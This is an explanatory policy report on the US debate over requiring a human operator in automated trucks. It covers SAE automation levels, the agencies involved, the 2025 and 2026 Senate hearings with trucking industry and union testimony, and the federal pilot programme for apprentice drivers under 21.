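# Human drivers in automated trucks: the Senate debate over supervision in the cab

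## Automation levels, federal agencies and the people who may sit in a truck cab

An automated truck is a heavy truck with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task in at least some conditions. Congress, federal regulators and the states face the question of whether the law should still require a person in the cab when a truck can drive itself, and what that person should have to do there. A human-operator requirement is a rule that a qualified person be in the cab while the truck drives itself. On 22 July 2025, a US Senate subcommittee heard from trucking companies and a union on the subject. The hearing also covered a different kind of supervision, in which an experienced driver rides beside an apprentice.

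### The six levels of automation

Engineers and regulators describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5, defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an association of engineers that writes technical standards. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) adopted SAE's levels in 2017.

An SAE automation level depends on who performs the dynamic driving task and who responds when the system fails or reaches conditions outside its design. SAE calls this response the fallback. The dynamic driving task covers steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. It does not include choosing a destination or a departure time.

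| Level | What the system does | What the person does | A truck example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | Drives throughout | The truck brakes by itself when a car stops short; the driver does everything else |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control keeps the gap to the vehicle ahead while the driver steers |
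| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system at once | Cruise control and lane centring work together on an interstate |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks | The truck drives itself through a traffic jam and calls the driver back at a crash scene |
| 4 | Does the whole task and the fallback in set conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold | The truck drives itself from on-ramp to off-ramp |
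| 5 | Does the whole task and the fallback wherever a human could drive | Nothing | The truck takes a load down any road that a human driver could manage |

An automation level applies to a feature while it is running, not to the truck itself. The same truck can be at Level 4 on the interstate and at Level 0 ten minutes later on the road to the warehouse. The level also depends on the system's design rather than on how people behave, so a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver.

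At Level 2 the driver must catch the system's mistakes without any prompt. At Level 3 a qualified person must respond when the system signals for help, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. A Level 4 system needs no response from anyone. If a part fails, the truck must bring itself to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. It might pull onto the shoulder or stop in the lane.

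### Why the dispute is about Level 4

A Level 4 system works only within its "operational design domain", SAE's term for the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which its makers designed it. SAE gives the example of a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its domain includes only the port and one prescribed route, in daytime.

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies and their drivers, has the most to decide here of any federal agency. *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2019) set out the agency's early thinking and invited comments on possible new rules. FMCSA saw little to change at the lower levels of automation. Its follow-up notice, *Safe Integration of Automated Driving Systems (ADS)-Equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)* (2023), repeated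 that at Levels 0 to 3 a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel at all times, either driving or ready to take over. Level 5 would remove any technical need for a driver on any road, but the 2019 notice treated Level 5 trucks as a future development.

A Level 4 truck may need a driver for one part of a trip and not for another. Some developers told FMCSA that they were building trucks to run between highway exits with nobody aboard, and that a human would drive the local roads at each end if necessary. FMCSA expected early Level 4 services to have a person either ride in the cab, to switch between automated and human driving without stopping, or wait at a set place to take the wheel. While the truck is inside its domain, SAE classes anyone in the cab as a passenger, even in the driver's seat. Any duty that person has comes from the employer or the law, not from the design of the system.

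The developer Kodiak AI expected to launch a driverless long-haul service by the end of 2026, according to *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026).

### Who may be in the cab, and who may help from outside it

An ordinary driver does the driving, perhaps with help from Level 1 or 2 features, and answers for it from start to finish.

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat while an automated driving system drives. They watch the system and the road and take over when needed. Developers use safety drivers when they test trucks on public roads. The task differs from ordinary driving because the person may go hours without steering and then have to act quickly.

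An observer rides in the truck but is not responsible for driving it or correcting the ADS's mistakes. An observer might keep notes on the system, look after the cargo or speak to police at the roadside. A human-operator requirement could therefore mean quite different things, depending on whether the law requires a safety driver or would accept an observer.

In the federal apprentice pilot, an experienced driver sits beside an apprentice aged 18 to 20 and supervises the apprentice's driving. The truck need not have an ADS. Evidence about how well this arrangement works is about training young drivers, and applying it to automated trucks requires further argument.

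A remote assistant gives an automated truck information or advice from another place when the ADS meets something it cannot handle. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane that looks too big to drive over. The assistant sees through the vehicle's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to go on. The ADS still does all the steering and braking. A remote driver, by contrast, operates the vehicle from a distance. In 2023, FMCSA held that the rules for drivers in the cab, such as those on licences, drug tests and medical fitness, should also apply to remote drivers. It had no settled view on remote assistants, and asked the public whether to limit their hours or the number of trucks each could look after.

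### What NHTSA, FMCSA and the states each control

Different authorities oversee an automated truck itself, the company running it and its driving on the road. DOT's *Automated Vehicles*, a public summary, outlines this division.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of vehicles and their equipment, and it treats the ADS as equipment. It writes standards for new vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls, so its rules fall mainly on manufacturers. For example, it recently proposed to allow special lights on vehicles that are driving themselves and to drop manual controls that such vehicles do not need, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in October in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*.

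FMCSA regulates the companies that run trucks between states, and their drivers. Its rules cover who is fit to drive, how long drivers may work, and how companies inspect, repair and operate their vehicles. A federal rule about a person in the cab would most naturally come from FMCSA. The agency has been working on rules for automated trucks for years, and according to Lockridge it had scheduled a formal proposal for August 2026 but had not published it by early September.

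The states license drivers, register vehicles, and write and enforce traffic law. FMCSA sets the minimum standards for the commercial driver's licence, which a person needs to drive a heavy truck, and state agencies issue it.

If an automated truck runs a red light, state police can enforce the traffic law. FMCSA can check whether the company maintained the truck and kept it within its operating domain. NHTSA can examine whether the system has a defect that affects every truck using it. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a legal briefing on DOT's automated vehicle strategy, *America Leads* (2026), points out that the violation itself may count as evidence of such a defect.

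That strategy, which DOT released on 3 September 2026, does not change the division of powers and creates no binding duties. States can therefore still set different conditions for automated trucks, and a truck on a long route may be subject to several sets of them. Congress could change this through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law.

### Hours of service

Federal hours-of-service rules limit how long a truck driver may drive and work before resting. FMCSA's 2019 notice gives the basic limits for drivers who carry freight:

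- no more than 11 hours of driving in a work shift;
- no driving after the 14th hour from the start of the working day;
- at least 10 hours off duty in a row before the next shift;
- no driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days.

A driver who starts work at 6 a.m. must stop driving by 8 p.m., even if loading delays have used up half the day. The weekly count can restart after 34 consecutive hours off duty.

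Congress and FMCSA limited driving hours because people get tired. An automated driving system doesn't, and FMCSA noted in 2023 that a Level 4 or 5 truck could run almost continuously apart from refuelling and maintenance. If someone has to be in the cab, how long the truck can run depends largely on how the rules classify that person's time. FMCSA's preliminary view in 2019 was that anyone at the controls of an automated truck should record the time as driving. Under that view, someone working aboard who was not responsible for taking control would be on duty but not driving, and someone in the sleeper berth could record the time as a member of a two-driver team does now.

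On that approach a safety driver uses up the 11 hours as an ordinary driver does, and the truck must stop or change drivers when they run out. An observer's time would count towards the weekly total but not the 11 hours, and the 14-hour clock would keep running for an observer who meant to drive later in the day. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Proposes Study of Autonomous Trucks and Team Drivers* describes the agency's plan for a driving-simulator study of people who share a trip with a Level 4 truck, with a view to possible relief from the hours limits.

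### Pilot programmes and exemptions

In a federal pilot programme, an agency lets a limited group do something the rules otherwise forbid, for a limited time and on set conditions, and collects data on the results. The apprentice pilot let drivers under 21 cross state lines on this basis. In a letter that the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) quoted in July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called for a more ambitious kind of pilot, a voluntary one for automated vehicles "with preemptive authority", meaning that it would override state laws.

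An exemption lifts a particular rule for particular companies or vehicles, usually for a fixed period and with conditions attached. It is meant to let them operate, whereas a pilot program is meant to gather information. For instance, federal rules require a driver who stops at the roadside to set out warning triangles behind the truck, which is impossible when nobody is aboard. In October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption that allows driverless trucks to use flashing beacons instead (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*). NHTSA also grants exemptions from vehicle standards. Fischer mentions one from 2026 that permits commercial robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals.

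### The three organisations

The American Trucking Associations (ATA) represents trucking companies, including large carriers, and suppliers to the industry. Its president, Chris Spear, testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's July hearing, recorded in *Shifting Gears* (2025), that the industry employs 8.5 million people, 3.5 million of them truck drivers. With driverless trucks, a big carrier could save on wages and keep its trucks moving during the hours when a driver would have to rest, while suppliers would have new equipment to sell. Requiring a human operator would remove much of that gain, and differing state rules would make long routes harder to plan. FreightWaves' *Driverless trucks debated ahead of proposed regulations* reports that ATA asked FMCSA early on to state in its rules that a Level 4 or 5 truck may run with no human aboard.

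The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) represents small operators, many of whom own one truck and drive it themselves. Its executive vice president, Lewie Pugh, was an owner-operator for nearly 23 years. Owner-operators earn their living by driving, so a truck that needs no driver mostly replaces their own work. They could also have to bid for loads against fleets with no drivers to pay. Requiring those fleets to keep somebody in the cab would reduce that disadvantage, but an expensive equipment mandate would hurt small operators more than large carriers, which can spread the cost.

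The International Brotherhood of Teamsters is a union with more than one million members in the United States and Canada, in trucking and other trades. Driverless trucks threaten its drivers' jobs and, with them, the union's bargaining power. A human-operator requirement would protect jobs in the cab but not necessarily wages, because an employer might argue that an observer, or even a safety driver, should earn less than someone who drives the truck all day.

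## What senators and witnesses said about drivers in automated trucks

The July 2025 hearing lasted about an hour and a half, and automation took up only a small part of it. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who chairs the subcommittee, wanted ideas for the surface transportation reauthorization, the multi-year highway bill Congress uses to renew road and truck-safety programmes. Senators also asked about cargo theft, tariffs, fuel taxes and driver training. Four witnesses testified: Spear for ATA, Pugh for OOIDA, Teamsters general president Sean O'Brien, and Fred Ferguson of the American Bus Association.

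Nearly all the discussion of automated trucks in the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript comes in two rounds of questions. Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, led the first, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the full committee, led the second. Both men questioned only Spear and O'Brien on this subject.

### The remarks about apprentices

Before Peters spoke, Young asked about a different kind of supervision, in which an experienced driver rides with an apprentice under 21. He had worked for years on the law behind the federal apprentice pilot, and he complained that the Biden administration had added burdensome requirements to the pilot. Spear agreed and blamed the low enrolment partly on a requirement for inward-facing cameras, which record or analyse the driver. He told Young, "You already have supervision with the experienced driver in the cab."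 Pugh replied that he did not think the cameras had anything to do with the low enrolment.

None of this concerned automated trucks. Peters changed the subject when his turn came, and no witness went on to propose an experienced driver or a camera for automated trucks. O'Brien took no part in Young's exchange. Spear argued against putting a camera on a trainee who already had a supervisor, which does not show whether he thought an automated driving system needed one.

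### O'Brien's case for a human operator

Peters told the witnesses that he had long championed the safety benefits of automated vehicles, as long as companies deployed them responsibly and openly. He asked Spear and O'Brien which two or three principles mattered most in a federal framework.

O'Brien answered that the biggest threat to trucking was commercial vehicles "not requiring human operators", and that keeping operators in them was the union's priority. When Cruz asked a similar question a few minutes later, O'Brien again began by calling for human operators. His reasons were jobs, public safety and wear on the roads.

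On jobs, he repeated the figure of 3.5 million truck drivers from Spear's opening statement and asked where those people would go if machines replaced them. That number covers drivers of every kind, including many who work locally or handle awkward loads. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts later put the number of long-haul jobs at about 900,000. Developers of Level 4 trucks are starting with long highway runs, so Markey's figure is probably the better guide to how many jobs are at risk first, although it too is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

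O'Brien also thought automation could make drivers harder to find well before it replaced any. He told Cruz that people would hesitate to train for an occupation with an uncertain future, which would lend some credibility to the industry's talk of a driver shortage. Nobody took up this point. The worry is reasonable, but requiring trucks to keep an operator would address it only if recruits expected the requirement to last.

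His safety argument drew on his experience driving oversized loads, and he said the best computer on the road was still a human being. He appealed to the senators as parents, asking Cruz whether he would want his family in a minivan next to a truck with no human at the controls. He mentioned failures during tests and the worries of law enforcement groups, but he named no crash and gave no crash rate. Spear offered no figures to show that driverless trucks were safer.

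A useful comparison would be between crashes per mile for automated trucks and for ordinary trucks on similar roads. In a letter for the hearing record, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said that 5,472 people were killed in crashes involving large trucks in 2023. Virtually all of those trucks had a human driver. The Teamsters' written statement cited a federal finding that fatigue contributes to at least 13 percent of large-truck crashes. The union used that finding to oppose longer driving hours, but it is also one of the better arguments for automated trucks, which do not get tired.

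The argument about road wear is the weakest of the three. O'Brien warned that automated trucks would damage roads, bridges and off-ramps if the law allowed them to be heavier or longer, or to travel at more times of day. A truck's weight does the damage, whoever is driving. Advocates cited research that a 10 percent increase in a heavy truck's weight raises the damage to bridges by 33 percent. Congress can set weight limits without deciding whether to require an operator, and the union's written statement dealt with truck size and weight separately from automation. An automated truck that doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest could cover more miles in a week, but total wear would rise only if trucks as a whole hauled more freight or made more trips.

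O'Brien did not ask Congress to stop the technology, and he told Cruz that the union was not trying to impede anything that made business more efficient. His second principle, after human operators, was that employers should create new jobs as they introduced automation. He pointed to the labour agreement at the East Coast ports, where he said the union had accepted efficiencies in return for job protection. He knew the agreement from his seat on the board of the Massachusetts Port Authority.

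He never explained whether the operator would be a safety driver or only an observer, and neither Peters nor Cruz asked. The distinction affects all of O'Brien's concerns, because an observer asleep in the berth would still have a job but would do little to protect the family in the minivan.

### Spear's case for one standard

Spear's first principle was uniformity. "We need one standard, not 50," he told Cruz, and he counted 16 states that already had laws on automated vehicles. He was concerned about interstate commerce, because under differing state laws a driverless truck might have to stop at a state line to pick up a person.

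This is compatible with O'Brien's position. Congress could give both men what they literally asked for by requiring an operator in every state, but ATA would not welcome that because it wants trucks to be able to run with nobody aboard. The disagreement is over what the federal standard should contain and whether a state may be stricter, though neither senator put it that way in the oral session.

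Spear answered O'Brien's question about jobs by saying that there was a shortage of drivers, so even fully driverless trucks would not displace anyone. He called the threat to jobs "a red herring". O'Brien did not accept that there was a shortage. In its written statement, the union quoted a 2024 National Academies study that found that standard economic principles do not support claims of a lasting shortage in long-distance trucking.

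Even if Spear was right about the shortage, his argument has a limit. According to the Teamsters, the industry was claiming to be short of 60,000 drivers or more. Automated trucks could fill that many places without putting anyone out of work, but any more would compete with drivers who had jobs. ATA expected trucking companies to need about 1.2 million new drivers over a decade, mostly because freight was growing and older drivers were retiring, so a gradual change could happen through retirement rather than dismissal. There would still be fewer driving jobs and fewer union members than there would otherwise have been.

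Spear also used the ports as an example, saying that none of the 65 in the United States ranks among the world's 50 most productive. He concluded that the economy needed both more workers and more technology. O'Brien had used the same ports to show that a union could bargain for job protection when new machinery came in, so the example favours neither man. It also has little to do with whether a truck on an interstate needs somebody in the cab.

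### How Level 4 dropped out of the discussion

Spear told Peters that there were five levels of automation, that the first four required a driver "engaged in the operation" of the vehicle, and that only Level 5 was driverless. He was wrong about Level 4 under the SAE definitions, because a Level 4 vehicle needs no driver while it is operating within its domain.

His own example points to the mistake. He expected driverless trucks to appear first in the Southwest, where the weather suits them, and later in Wyoming and his home state of Nebraska. A truck that can drive itself only in certain places and in good weather is Level 4, whereas a Level 5 truck could handle a Nebraska winter about as well as a human driver.

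Cruz then repeated Spear's error when he asked O'Brien for the union's view of Levels 1 to 4, which he said "fall short of removing the driver". O'Brien replied that he was not familiar with "one through five" and returned to the threat to jobs. Neither Peters nor anyone else corrected the error before the hearing ended.

When Spear said that full autonomy was "a ways out", Cruz asked for a number, and Spear estimated 10 to 15 years for the country as a whole, or roughly 2035 to 2040. That may well be a sensible estimate for trucks that can go anywhere, but it doesn't apply to trucks running without drivers on routes that suit them, which some companies were already operating. In a written question after the hearing, Young mentioned that Level 4 trucks with nobody driving were operating on some roads in Texas, Cruz's home state.

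A human-operator requirement passed that summer would have applied immediately to the trucks in Texas. If Spear's description had been right, the requirement would have cost the industry nothing for at least a decade, since every truck below Level 5 would have needed a driver anyway, and Congress could have postponed the question. ATA and the Teamsters disagreed most about trucks like these, but the senators heard almost nothing about them.

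Speakers also confused the levels elsewhere in the hearing. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked whether automatic emergency braking could prevent crashes like the one that killed two brothers, Brad and Chad Gunter. A truck with its cruise control set to 65 miles per hour had left Interstate 40 and hit their blacksmith shop without braking. Spear answered that the technology worked and linked it to "level one to four", but SAE classifies braking that intervenes only momentarily as Level 0. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio described trucks from 2010 or earlier as Level 0 and therefore without safety technology, but a truck with emergency braking and no other automation is also Level 0.

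The witnesses hardly differed on emergency braking. O'Brien told Luján that nobody at the table would object to technology that could prevent a crash when a driver fell asleep. The Gunter case is therefore a strong argument for helping drivers, and both men accepted it, but deciding whether to remove the driver requires separate evidence.

ATA corrected Spear's account in a written reply to Young, who had asked about the benefits of driverless Level 4 and Level 5 trucks and when to expect them more widely. ATA wrote that Levels 1 to 3 require a human driver, while Levels 4 and 5 do not require a human "to be engaged with the driving task" when the automation is on. It gave no date for wider use, and called the small deployments in Texas and elsewhere in the Southwest promising, but "not enough to fully understand the safety of driverless commercial vehicles".

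That last admission puts ATA closer to its opponents than the oral exchanges suggest, because both sides accepted that the safety evidence was incomplete. ATA concluded that companies should run more Level 4 trucks under federal oversight, with DOT collecting and publishing the data, while the Teamsters concluded that a human should stay in the truck. Companies could gather much of the same data with a safety driver ready to step in, but this cannot show how well the system performs without one.

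### What the organisations put in writing

The Teamsters' prepared statement covered government powers in more detail than O'Brien's testimony, but it was less direct about drivers in the cab and did not spell out a rule that every automated truck must carry an operator. The union asked Congress to adopt policy principles it had published in 2023 and to order both NHTSA and FMCSA to write rules for automated vehicles. It objected that companies testing or running such vehicles had only one special federal duty, to report serious crashes to NHTSA, while the same government regulates the size of hazardous-material signs down to the millimetre.

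The comparison is fair as a complaint about missing rules, but the union exaggerated when it described the vehicles as free to roam the country "without oversight". NHTSA can order a recall if a driving system is defective, and FMCSA's ordinary rules on maintenance and operation still apply to the companies. But federal law did not require a driving system to pass a test before a truck runs without a driver.

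The union also asked Congress not to override the states, especially on whether trucks may operate "without the presence of human drivers" and what data states may collect. It praised the subcommittee's members for a recent vote against restricting state action on artificial intelligence. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the full committee's senior Democrat, later asked in writing whether Congress should stop states from acting when no federal safety requirements existed. O'Brien called that "unequivocally bad policy". He accepted that the federal government should set equipment standards but argued that states should continue to have a say in how automated vehicles operate on their roads.

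His answer helps to explain why the union wanted both federal rules and freedom for states to go further. If federal rules set only a minimum, a state could still require a driver even where Congress did not. If they also set a maximum, states could not add that requirement, and the union would have to win it in Congress. ATA has the opposite interest, because one strict state in the middle of a route can make the whole route impractical for driverless trucks.

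In its statement, ATA made two separate requests about federal authority. It asked for a national framework for testing and using automated vehicles, under which DOT could grant exemptions, interpret its rules, investigate problems and demand data. The second request concerned NHTSA's authority. Since 1966, a federal vehicle safety standard has stopped states from setting a different standard on the same subject, and ATA wanted Congress to reaffirm this and narrow an exception for lawsuits. The 1966 law governs how manufacturers build vehicles, while a state law about who must be aboard is more naturally a rule about how companies operate them. A stronger role for NHTSA would therefore not by itself have given Spear his single standard.

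The statement was more careful about jobs than Spear had been in person. ATA expected drivers' duties to change but argued that trucking would still need drivers because freight, terrain and weather vary so much. Its examples were livestock, liquids, hazardous materials and oversized loads. These are good reasons to expect that many drivers will keep working, but they are less reassuring for those who haul ordinary trailers between warehouses on sunny interstates, the work developers are automating first.

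OOIDA did not mention automation in its prepared statement, and nobody asked Pugh about it at the hearing. His view appears only in a written answer to Young, who had asked about safety technology and outdated rules in general. Pugh wrote that OOIDA had not yet seen any assurance that automated vehicles could operate as safely as human drivers. He thought they might improve safety in some conditions but would create new risks. He also criticised DOT for working on rules whose usefulness would depend on how the technology performed. OOIDA wanted mandatory testing, safety requirements and crash reports that the public could easily see.

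Pugh did not ask for an operator in every cab, which is a little surprising because OOIDA's members earn their living by driving. But the association objects to many federal mandates, and in the same answer Pugh called on Congress to repeal the one requiring electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours. His position would let Congress wait for performance data before deciding who must be aboard.

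Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety made the most precise proposal. In a letter dated the day before the hearing, it asked for a licensed driver behind the wheel of every automated truck "for the foreseeable future". The driver would need an extra endorsement on their commercial licence and training with a minimum number of hours at the wheel. They would have to understand the system's operating domain, monitor the system and drive the truck when necessary.

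The group wanted strict rules for remote operators too. They should hold a US licence for the type of vehicle, have special training and experience, work limited hours, and never have to oversee more than one vehicle in real time. Under that last rule, a company would save much less on labour than if each operator could oversee ten trucks, even with every cab empty. Advocates gave safety reasons for its proposal, including delays in the communication link and the narrower view from an office. For the Teamsters, the rule would preserve some jobs, though not necessarily for truck drivers or at a driver's pay.

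The letter offers limited evidence for its proposal. Advocates pointed to serious and fatal crashes of passenger vehicles with various levels of automation, and reasoned that similar failures in a heavy truck could do far more harm. Trucks are heavier and do take longer to stop. But a list of crashes cannot show whether automated trucks crash more or less often than ordinary ones, and cars with different levels of automation fail in different ways. At Level 2, for instance, a crash may happen because the human supervisor stopped paying attention, which does not support relying on a human supervisor at Level 4. The group also cited its own December 2024 poll, in which 88 percent of adults were concerned about sharing the road with driverless trucks, but the poll does not measure how dangerous the trucks are.

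### The hearings of 2017 and 2026

Spear and the Teamsters had already argued over automated trucks in the Senate on 13 September 2017, when the full Commerce Committee held a hearing on whether a planned bill about self-driving cars should also cover heavy trucks. Spear wanted trucks included so that one national framework would cover them instead of a patchwork of state laws. Ken Hall, then the union's general secretary-treasurer, wanted them left out because he thought they raised different and potentially more serious problems for safety and workers. The committee's bill left trucks out, and it never became law.

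Hall had asked Congress to hold back, but by 2025 the union had changed its tactics. Because federal legislation had left trucks out, automated trucks had no federal rules of their own, and companies had begun to run them with nobody driving. O'Brien therefore asked Congress to act. The union still had the same worries about jobs and safety, and ATA still wanted national rules.

In February 2026 the full committee held another hearing on self-driving vehicles, this time about passenger cars. Waymo and Tesla sent witnesses, but ATA and the Teamsters did not testify. Waymo's chief safety officer acknowledged, in response to questions from Markey, that some of the people who assist its cars remotely work in the Philippines. Advocates had raised the possibility of remote operators in another country in its letter on trucks the previous summer. Waymo's remote staff advise the cars but do not drive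 them, so a licence requirement written for remote drivers might not cover these workers.

Senators returned to heavy trucks on 9 June 2026, at a hearing of Young's subcommittee on transport technology. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need for Speed* (2026) lists the witnesses as Spear, Cole Scandaglia of the Teamsters, and the heads of the Association of American Railroads and ITS America, a transport technology association. It does not list OOIDA, Advocates or any company that builds automated trucks. The Eno Center for Transportation's *The Need for Speed* (2026) describes a discussion centred on automated railway track inspection and standards for autonomous trucks, in which senators weighed innovation against safety and worker protection.

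Spear (2026), in *Statement of Chris Spear*, gave ATA's support to the section on automated trucks in the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway bill that the House transportation committee had approved. Among other things, the section would create a safety standard based on how the trucks perform, and settle who is liable and how the hours-of-service rules apply while an automated driving system is in control. It would also let DOT override state laws when it judged this necessary. This is looser than "one standard, not 50", because a state law would stand until DOT overrode it.

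The section on autonomous trucks in Spear's new statement dropped some of his 2025 arguments. It did not mention the SAE levels or an estimate of 10 to 15 years, and it no longer relied on a driver shortage. Spear instead stressed growth, citing an industry report that autonomous vehicles had covered more than 360 million miles on US public roads, roughly double the total at the time of his previous appearance. The doubling shows how fast the industry is growing, but it does not show how safe autonomous trucks are, because the figure is not specific to trucks and the miles robotaxis drive in cities are weak evidence of how safely an 80,000-pound vehicle drives at highway speed.

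Spear's central claim about drivers had hardly changed. In 2025 he had described the technology as enhancing drivers, not displacing them, and in 2026 he promised "an evolution—not an elimination—of the job". He wrote that drivers would always have a crucial role in a logistics system that includes automated trucks. The Teamsters could agree with all of this and still object, because drivers could have a role in the system without riding in every truck. For example, a driver who collects trailers at a highway exit and takes them the last ten miles has a role in Spear's system, even if nobody was in the truck that brought them there.

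## How the federal apprentice pilot used an experienced driver as supervisor

A 1970 federal rule sets the minimum age for driving a commercial truck across state lines at 21. States can license younger drivers for trips within their borders, so an 18-year-old may haul freight across Texas but not from Kansas City, Missouri, to neighboring Kansas City, Kansas. From 2022 to 2025, the apprentice pilot waived the age rule for a small group but required an experienced driver to supervise them, as Spear had mentioned to Young.

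### How a pilot gets its safety conditions

FMCSA runs pilots under a general statute, 49 U.S.C. 31315, which limits each one to three years. The agency must publish a detailed plan and invite comments before a pilot begins, and report its findings and recommendations to Congress when it ends. According to FMCSA's *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program* (2022), the notice that established the apprentice pilot, the agency must also design the safety measures to achieve at least as much safety as the ordinary rules would.

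In a pilot, FMCSA in effect replaces one protection with others. Here it replaced the age limit with supervision, extra equipment on the truck, and checks on the participating companies and drivers. The agency has to predict whether the new protections will be enough before anyone has driven under them. It therefore monitors the results and can end a pilot early if safety falls short.

The test is hard to pass when little data exists. In 2003 FMCSA rejected the Truckload Carriers Association's request for a pilot program for younger drivers because of insufficient data, according to FMCSA's *Qualifications of Drivers* (2026). Since pilot programs are meant to collect data, a strict reading of the test could keep the agency from ever finding out whether its caution was justified.

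FMCSA normally sets the conditions of a pilot itself. In September 2020 it proposed a pilot for drivers aged 18 to 20 with two probationary periods, of 120 and 280 hours. It received 191 separate comments, with 127 supporting the plan and 50 opposing it. Supporters included ATA. Opponents, including OOIDA, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates major accidents, argued that young drivers are more easily distracted and crash more often.

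The agency never launched that pilot. Congress instead put nearly the same design into section 23022 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on 15 November 2021, and gave DOT 60 days to set up the new pilot. FMCSA published its notice on the sixtieth day.

Once the conditions were in the statute, FMCSA could no longer relax them. Most commenters on the truck equipment thought that requiring it might keep small companies out. FMCSA agreed that it might, but said it had to require the equipment because Congress had. DOT also added its own conditions, including a camera facing the driver, but Congress overruled them in March 2024. FMCSA could likewise choose who had to be in the cab in a pilot program for automated trucks, unless Congress had already decided.

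### From probation to driving alone

Apprentices had to hold a commercial driver's licence before joining. The pilot also excluded people with certain offences in the previous two years, such as drink-driving or leaving the scene of a crash. Each apprentice then went through two periods of probation.

| Stage | Minimum time | Skills the employer had to confirm | Who was in the cab |
|---|---|---|---|
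| First probation | 120 hours on duty, at least 80 of them driving | Interstate, city, rural two-lane and evening driving; safety awareness; managing speed and space; lane control; checking mirrors; turning; following and logging the hours-of-service rules | Apprentice at the wheel, experienced driver in the passenger seat |
| Second probation | 280 hours on duty, at least 160 of them driving | Reversing and manoeuvring in tight spaces; inspecting the truck; fuelling; weighing and distributing loads; coupling trailers; planning routes | Apprentice at the wheel, experienced driver in the passenger seat |
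| After probation, until the age of 21 | None | None, unless a crash or violation led to retraining | Apprentice, with no supervisor required |

Together the two periods required at least 400 hours on duty, including 240 hours of driving. At the federal limit of 60 hours in seven days, an apprentice would need nearly seven weeks to finish, and longer on an ordinary schedule.

The employer, not FMCSA or a state examiner, decided whether the apprentice had mastered each skill. A company that sees a driver every day is in a good position to judge, but it also has a reason to hurry, because it pays two people per truck during probation.

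Section 23022 set out who could be an experienced driver. The person had to:

- be at least 26 years old;
- have held a commercial driver's licence for the past two years;
- have had no preventable crash serious enough to report to DOT, and no traffic violation carrying licence points, in those two years;
- have at least five years' experience of driving commercial vehicles across state lines.

A safe driver could meet these requirements without being able to teach, and the definition included no training in how to supervise. That may not matter much for someone who has trained new drivers before, but a driver with a clean record may not notice another person's bad habits or explain them well.

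Congress also did not require a second set of controls. An experienced driver in the passenger seat could coach the apprentice, warn of a hazard or tell them to pull over, but could not normally reach the brake pedal. A safety driver in an automated truck, by contrast, sits at the controls. The experienced driver probably did more to prevent dangerous situations, by getting the apprentice to slow down early or leave a bigger gap, than to rescue the truck at the last second.

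During both periods of probation, the apprentice could drive only a truck with an active braking system to avoid or soften collisions, an automatic or automated manual transmission, a forward-facing camera that recorded incidents, and a speed limiter set to 65 miles per hour, including under adaptive cruise control. Even after probation, apprentices in the pilot could not carry passengers or hazardous materials, pull two or three trailers, or drive tankers.

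Supervising used up the experienced driver's working hours, because the pilot's definitions generally counted time in the passenger seat as time on duty. The exception was up to three hours just before or after a long rest in the sleeper berth. An ordinary two-driver team can keep a truck moving because one person sleeps in the berth while the other drives. During probation, the experienced driver had to be in the passenger seat while the apprentice drove, and so could not sleep in the berth. The company therefore paid for a second driver without getting the extra driving hours a second driver usually provides.

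If an apprentice had a reportable, preventable crash or a violation that carried licence points, the employer had to retrain them until they could show all the required skills again. The employer decided how much retraining was enough. It also sent FMCSA monthly records of miles, hours, crashes and violations, and had 24 hours to report any crash that injured or killed someone.

After probation, apprentices could drive alone between states, though the monthly reports continued until they turned 21. Advocates' proposal for automated trucks has no comparable point at which supervision ends. A rule modelled more closely on the apprentice pilot would specify what an automated driving system had to demonstrate before the truck could run without an operator in the cab.

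### Who was in the cab in other federal trials

The apprentice pilot was the second that Congress had ordered for drivers under 21. The first came from a 2015 highway law, and FMCSA ran it from 2019 to 2022. It was open to a limited number of drivers aged 18 to 20 who had learned to drive heavy vehicles in the military, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Driver Apprenticeship Pilot Program*, a briefing updated in November 2026. Congress relied on these drivers' previous training rather than on a supervisor in the passenger seat. FreightWaves described the results of both pilots as lacklustre, so accompanied driving cannot fully explain the apprentice pilot's poor take-up.

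Federal trials of truck platooning, in which trucks follow one another closely under partly automatic control, needed no special condition about supervision because FMCSA's ordinary rules already required a driver in each cab. In a 2017 Federal Highway Administration demonstration on Interstate 66 in Virginia, for example, three trucks with Level 1 automation controlled their own speed and spacing while the drivers steered. For a trial of Level 4 trucks, Congress or FMCSA would have to decide whether anyone should ride along, as Congress did for the apprentices.

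### How many people took part

Congress allowed up to 3,000 apprentices in the pilot at any one time. FMCSA planned for about 4,800 over three years, because some would leave or turn 21. It also planned for 1,000 trucking companies and a pool of about 6,000 experienced drivers.

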